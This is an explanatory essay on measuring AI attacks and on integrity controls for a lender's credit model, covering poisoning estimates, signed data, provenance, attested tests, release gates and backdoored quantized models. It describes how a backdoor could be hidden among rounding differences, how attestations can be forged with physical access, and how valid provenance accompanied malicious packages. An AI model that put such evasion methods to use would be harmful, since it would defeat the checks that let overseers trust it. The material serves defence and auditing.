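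Rising incident counts don't show that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because people also use them more. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate, from OpenAI's figures and other sources, that harmful chatbot replies in American conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the number of such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful reply fell from 60% to 33%.

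Neither database can be used to work out what share of incidents are attacks. The OECD's entries list the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and often the system's autonomy, but not whether anyone intended the harm. The AI Incident Database can store an attacker's intent, but Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that contributors fill in such fields inconsistently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's several classification schemes to the whole database.

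MIT's incident tracker uses AI to label incidents, including whether the harm was intentional. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), every model tested matched the experts' agreed labels for cause at least as well as the two experts had matched each other. The test covered only ten incidents, so it shows little about how well the models label unusual cases.

Both databases include the Replit deletion, but most of the lender's failures would not appear in either. A forgotten copy of an application that breached data protection law could count as an OECD incident, but only if a journalist wrote about it. A skipped test that harmed nobody would be even less likely to appear.

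### Surveys of practitioners

A survey can in principle uncover failures that never made the news, because it asks the people who build and run the systems. The best-known early survey is from 2020, when Siva Kumar and colleagues studied 28 companies in 11 industries. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) summarizes the survey and reports that only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to making their models resistant to attack. It also cites studies from 2021 and 2022 in which most practitioners were unfamiliar with attacks on machine learning. These results are now dated, and they concern preparation and knowledge, not how many companies had suffered an attack.

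*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), which also draws on earlier studies, reports that attacks on machine learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. Practitioners were most worried about poisoning and model theft, while most research dealt with evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to make a trained model give a wrong answer. These worries are weak evidence of how often each attack occurs, since people can fear attacks they have never seen.

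*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) asks survey respondents more directly whether they have encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project, and then how severe it was. Respondents could answer "yes" because of a real attack, a weakness that a colleague found in testing or a stolen password, and "no" because nothing happened or because nobody looked. A better survey for counting attacks would ask separately about confirmed attacks, suspected attacks and accidents, and then ask what checks would have revealed each.

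### Are attacks too rare to justify costly defences?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies do not need robust models, meaning models trained to resist attack. Training one can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and it usually makes more ordinary mistakes. They compare this loss of accuracy with the benefit of stopping attacks. If an attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake, the two balance when:

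z = A · p

Here A is the normal model's accuracy, p is the share of predictions that are attacks, and z is the accuracy that the robust model loses. Suppose the lender's model is right 95% of the time and one application in 100 is an attack. The robust model is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, even before counting the cost of the extra training.

The calculation depends on the costs. If only one application in 1,000 is an attack, the robust model is worth using only if it loses no more than 0.095 percentage points of accuracy. But if each successful attack costs the lender ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the limit rises to about 0.94 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not help recover it.

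They put the probability of a poisoning attack on an average company close to zero. They reviewed eight prominent cases of supposedly real attacks and found no example of poisoning by an attacker without full knowledge of the system. They think attackers usually have easier options, such as changing a patient's diagnosis by altering the medical record instead of manipulating the scan that a model reads. They also recommend cheaper protection, such as signing each training example and its label so that later changes are detectable.

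That protection would not stop the lender's broker, because his applications are already false when the lender signs them. The low estimate may not cover him either, since Raff and colleagues call such attacks unlikely "absent negligence", and a lender that never checks whether its applicants exist is negligent.

The main objection to their estimate is that successful poisoning is hard to detect. They based the probabilities on their own judgement and on documented cases, and excluded cases that relied only on human effort, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that found 89 real-world attack scenarios in two public collections, and add that many attacks go unreported or are discovered only after deployment. Raff and colleagues would probably reject some of the 89, because one of the collections, MITRE ATLAS, includes exercises by researchers.

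An absence of known cases proves little if successful poisoning attacks rarely become public. If each successful attack has a probability d of becoming public, the probability that n attacks all stay hidden is (1 − d)ⁿ. When d is one half, five attacks have about a 3% chance of all staying hidden. When d is one in 100, even 298 attacks have a 5% chance of all staying hidden. The dispute is therefore largely about d, which nobody has measured.

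There are reasons to think d is small. As with case reports, somebody must notice an incident and publish it, and for an incident to enter a database, somebody must also recognise that AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues add that failed attacks go unreported, and they could not classify trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, but customers would not report a well-made backdoor because they would notice nothing wrong.

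New legal duties may not help much. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities, but the authorities have no duty to publish or combine the reports. The Act's definition of a serious incident also leaves out near misses.

Many accidents stay hidden too, so the objection does not show that attacks outnumber accidents. Because both totals are too low by unknown amounts, the true ratio of attacks to accidents could be higher or lower than the one in the databases.

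The lender can still decide which defences to buy without knowing how common attacks are. Suppose a successful scheme by the broker would cost the lender £500,000. A limit on how many training records may come from one broker costs £5,000 a year, and a robust model costs £200,000 a year. If each measure would stop the scheme completely, the limit is worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds 1% a year, and the robust model when it exceeds 40%. At these invented prices, someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% should agree to buy the limit but not the robust model.

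## Tests of controls that cover the whole pipeline

A limit on each broker's records protects only one stage of a model's life. Engineers cover every stage by combining signatures, provenance records, attestation and release gates, so that each stage passes evidence to the next. Suppose the lender retrains its credit model in March and expects its auditor in April.

### Signing the training data

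The lender's data team puts 50,000 applications in a file, computes the file's hash and signs the hash with a private key. Before training starts, the training program recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the team's public key. If someone has changed even one label since the team signed the file, the check fails. *Sentry* (2025) describes the same steps for people who download models.

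The lender has to trust everyone who can use the key and everyone who handled the data before the team signed it, including the brokers. Old signatures stay valid, so an engineer who loads February's file by mistake will see no warning unless the program also checks the month.

Some tools use the same secret key to create evidence and to check it. *Modelstamp* (2026), which checks model files before a program loads them, offers this option. Its evaluation showed that anyone with the key can replace a file and produce valid evidence for the replacement. That may be acceptable within one team, but if the lender shared such a key with its auditor, nobody else could tell which of them had produced a given piece of evidence.

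### Provenance records for training

A provenance record states what went into a step, which software ran and what came out. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that writes these records automatically:

1. It hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage.
2. It runs the stage in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that other software on the machine cannot read or change.
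3. It signs a record of the hashes, the hardware and the software.
4. It puts the hashes of earlier records into each new one, which links the finished model to its data.
5. It stores the records in a public log built as a Merkle tree.

The auditor's software compares the hashes with a list of approved values and follows the links back to the data. She has to trust the log's operator, the chip maker and whoever approved the values, but not the company that rents computers to the lender or the site that stores the model. If the lender approved a training program with a backdoor in it, the records would still pass these checks.

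Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two projects that fine-tuned language models. Training took less than 8% longer, and reusing stored results cut checking time by up to half. They argue that Atlas would resist the attacks in their threat model, but they did not carry out any of them. Atlas had limited support for attesting work on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most large models. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) covered both CPUs and GPUs, with an overhead below 11% for common operations.

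Provenance can be accurate even when attackers have influenced the release process it describes. In May 2026, attackers got their code to run inside the release process of TanStack, a free software project, and published 84 malicious package files. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, explains that the packages carried valid provenance, which named the right source code and release process.

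The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, called this the first documented case of malware on that package registry with valid provenance at the standard's Level 3. SLSA disagrees, rating the registry's own provenance at Level 2, which does not require the platform to isolate builds from one another. It argues that true Level 3 isolation would have blocked the attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but both organizations agree that valid provenance identifies the pipeline and does not show that the product is safe. The lender's contractor could exploit the same gap if he can change the training pipeline, because every record would correctly identify the pipeline as the lender's own.

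### Tracing individual applications

Atlas hashes whole files, so its records could show that the broker's batch went into the March model but not what the batch did there. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, log the history of each training example instead. Their system, FG-Trac, records whether an example served for training or testing, when the program used it and how it affected particular predictions. To estimate that effect, it saves snapshots of the model during training and computes:

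I(a → b) = sum over snapshots of ∇L(w, a) · ∇L(w, b)

Here a is a training example, b is the case whose prediction is being explained, and ∇L(w, a) is the gradient of the loss on a with respect to the weights w. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning from a also reduced the error on b. In one test, a photograph of a deer scored between 8.85 and 12.14 for the other deer photographs it helped most, and about −1.6 for photographs of frogs, cats and horses.

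An investigator at the lender could take a doubtful approval and list the training applications that contributed most to it. If most came from one broker, she could investigate that broker next. Chen and colleagues did not test this on poisoned data. The scores also require a model with gradients, which rules out ordinary decision trees.

The overhead varies widely. Each pass through the training data took less than 2% longer for a simple image classifier, but 2.5 and 2.9 times as long for models that combined brain scans with patient details. Prediction time did not increase. The logs took up about 1.2 gigabytes for 60,000 images and 1.1 gigabytes for 871 patients. At those rates, logs for the lender's 50,000 applications would take up between 1 and 62 gigabytes for each monthly model.

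FG-Trac protects its logs with a Merkle tree and an outside checkpoint. All the recomputed hashes matched in a test where nobody had altered the logs. This shows that the check raised no false alarms, but not that it can catch tampering. Chen and colleagues state that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who deliberately suppress logging.

### Attested tests

The March model must now pass its tests, and the auditor wants evidence beyond the lender's word that it passed. An attestation is a signed statement that a particular step ran on particular inputs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses one to let two parties test a model without trusting each other.

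A computer starts a trusted execution environment, and its security chip signs a hash of the software inside. Once the lender and the auditor have both checked that hash, the lender sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in her encrypted test data. Neither can see what the other sent. The environment runs the test, and the chip signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test program and the data to the result. That statement goes into a public log. When the model is in use, another environment compares the model's hash with the logged one and runs the model only if the two match.

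This would also make it harder for the lender to run the tests six times and submit only the passing result. The auditor supplies the test data for each fresh environment, so she should know how many attempts there were.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a language model with 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their price table shows that this figure belongs to an ordinary processor without the protected environment. With it, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the GPU:

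5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48

Most of that gap comes from running without a GPU, since the protected environment itself only roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect the gap to narrow to about five times on GPUs that support attestation. They had compressed the model to fit in memory, which partly explains why it answered only 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% on the GPU. An attested score therefore applies to the compressed model and may be lower or higher than the original model's score.

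The lender's credit scorer is much smaller and would run well on an ordinary processor. Producing an attestation is quick in any case. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that an attestation covering both a processor and a GPU took about 1.18 seconds in tests.

The auditor has to trust both the chip maker and whoever houses the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge attestations, and chip makers regard this kind of attack as outside the protection they offer. An attestation from the lender's own server room would therefore be weak evidence, because the lender could have forged it. The test should run in a data centre that the lender cannot enter.

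A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its data, would remove the need to trust any hardware. But *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, a simple model that many lenders use. If training took ten minutes, the proof could take 3.6 to 29 days, for a model that the lender retrains every month.

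### The release gate

A release gate is a program that checks the collected evidence and decides whether a model may go live. The lender has to trust whoever can edit the gate's rules or grant exceptions.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks a language model. If the lender downloaded an unsigned model in a file format that can run code when it loads, the gate would quarantine the model and list the missing evidence. After a trial run in isolation, the gate could then block the model, for example if it had tried to contact an outside address.

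The paper proposes an approach but reports no results. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many attack steps trigger a rule, how long the checks take and how often the gate stops harmless files. They concede that static checks cannot fully detect subtle backdoors, so a lender would still need scanners and monitors built to find them.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that has run on credit data. Each requirement is an entry in a machine-readable file. The entry lists a measure, a threshold, the reason for the threshold and the response to a failure, which can be a silent note, a warning or a halt. The system runs the checks during training and saves the results with hashes of the data and the model, so the evidence is as recent as the model, whereas a manually written report may be months old.

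One test applied five rules to a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. The data passed four rules and failed the fifth, which compared age groups by dividing the lowest rate of favourable outcomes by the highest. The result was 0.286, and the rule required more than 0.50. Under the strictest setting, this failure would have stopped training.

The rule for gender required a ratio above 0.80, and the paper gives two values for it. The results list 0.818, a pass. But the rates reported for women and men were 35.16% and 27.68%, which give a fail:

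27.68 / 35.16 ≈ 0.787

An auditor who read only the word "pass" would miss the discrepancy, so she should recompute some of the results from the data. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues did not test the system against deliberate cheating, and they did not report how much extra computing time it needs. The first author founded the company that makes the software.

A gate also has to run before the release. In the TanStack attack, the project's tests failed and both release runs ended in an error, but the malicious packages were already public.

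### What a signature on a model proves

After the March model passes the gate, the lender signs the file. The signature proves that somebody with the lender's key released this exact file, but not that the model is accurate, fair or free of backdoors. If nobody noticed the contractor's backdoor, the signature on the backdoored model is still valid.

The signed file may not even be the one that runs. The language model that reads bank statements is probably a quantized copy made by someone other than the original developer. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest third party can sign a backdoored copy, and that no signature connects the copy to the developer's original.

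The obvious check is to repeat the conversion and compare the two files. This works well for ordinary software. Volunteers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a popular version of Linux, with identical results. But when Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models, they found that none recorded the software environment used for the conversion.

They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they worked out two missing details (a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each layer), their rebuilds matched seven of the eight files on one common type of processor and five on another.

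Those failures occurred because different compiler settings round numbers slightly differently, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. In the tests, an attacker who spread small changes over up to about 0.2% of the weights could hide them among the rounding differences. One compiler setting removed these differences on every machine tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text. With that setting, a mismatch would be evidence of tampering, but a model that matched perfectly would still contain any backdoor in the original.

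Chantasantitam and colleagues note that Atlas, Attestable Audits and similar systems describe the software at fixed moments, so an attacker who exploits a flaw while the right model is running could redirect a request to another model without changing the attestation. While the program runs, their own monitor checks its writes to memory. With the monitor, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, and the largest increase was under two milliseconds.

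### Controls for the five failures

The table compares these controls with others that each address one failure. "Both" means that a control works against an attack and a similar mistake, such as a mislabelled batch, a wrong model file or a log entry lost to a full disk. A dash means that the control helps little or not at all. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tested all these controls side by side.

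| Control | Misconfigured retention | Skipped validation | Data poisoning | Backdoor | Log tampering | If the lender is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data inventory and deletion tests | Accident only | — | — | — | — | Fails |
| Identity checks and broker limits | — | — | Both | — | — | Fails |
| Signed files | — | — | Both, for changes after signing | Both, for changes after signing | — | Fails |
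| Provenance records | Accident only | Both | Both, by tracing the source | Attack only | — | Fails if the lender controls the recording |
| Traces of individual records | Accident only | — | Both, by tracing the source | — | — | Fails |
| Attested training | — | — | — | Attack only, if the agreed program is clean | — | Holds if the lender cannot reach the machine |
| Attested tests | — | Both | — | Both, for a swapped file | — | Holds if the lender cannot reach the machine |
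| Release gate | — | Both | — | Both, for unsigned or unsafe files | — | Fails if the lender can edit the gate |
| Backdoor scanner | — | — | — | Attack only | — | Fails |
| Outside log checkpoints | — | — | — | — | Both, for later changes | Holds |
| Second record-keeper | — | — | — | — | Both, including missing entries | Holds if truly independent |

The controls that work even when the lender is dishonest all keep something outside the lender's control, such as a machine, a hash or a second record. No such control exists for retention. An employee who hides a copy of old applications can leave it out of the inventory, and a lender can leave the copy out of everything the auditor sees. An attestation can prove that a deletion program ran on a particular database, but not that no other copy exists.

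### Paperwork or safety

Critics can object that such systems reward organisations for producing evidence instead of safer models. A lender might tune its model to the five measures in its policy, choose thresholds that it already meets and stop looking for problems that no rule covers. The credit example gives this objection some support, since the age rule required a ratio of only 0.50 while the gender rule required 0.80. If the age threshold had been 0.25, the same model would have passed every check.

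The main reply is that automatic gates also stop ordinary mistakes. Schnabl and colleagues mention that their system keeps people from mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version of a model. A gate that requires a signed test report would also have caught the lender's release script, which treated a missing error report as a pass. These checks are worthwhile even when everyone is honest, and Facebook's experience with compulsory deletion rules suggests that people forget steps that no system requires.

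This reply is convincing for gates that block a release, but much less so for evidence that is only archived. The evaluations of Atlas, FG-Trac, Attestable Audits and the system tested on credit data did not measure whether organisations that used them had fewer failures, and the gate that Tan and colleagues propose has no results yet. The lender can reduce the risk of empty paperwork by having someone outside the development team set the thresholds and letting the auditor choose a few results to recompute.

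### What detailed logs expose

Keeping evidence about individual people also creates a new store of personal data. FG-Trac replaces each person's identifier with its SHA-256 hash, which hides little if the identifiers are easy to guess. If the lender's application numbers have eight digits, a computer that tries a million a second could hash all 100 million possibilities in 100 seconds and match every trace to an application. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the lender stores the key away from the logs.

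The traces can reveal more than the identifiers do. Chen and colleagues show one participant's audit page from a study of attention disorders. According to the page, the participant's data supported the predictions for 22 other people and worked against those for 36. The people whose predictions it supported most shared the participant's diagnosis, so anyone who knew a few of their diagnoses could probably guess the participant's. In the lender's case, the equivalent page might reveal who had defaulted.

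The lender's retention rule also applies to the traces. A trace of a rejected application is another copy that the deletion job must find after 180 days, and it may be stored in a log designed to resist deletion. The lender could delete expired traces and keep only their hashes, as it can with old log entries.

Attestable Audits avoids most of this by releasing only an overall score and a few hashes. But an investigator who suspects the broker of inventing borrowers cannot identify them from an overall score. The lender could keep detailed traces for a short time under restricted access, give the auditor only hashes and totals, and open individual traces when there is a specific suspicion.
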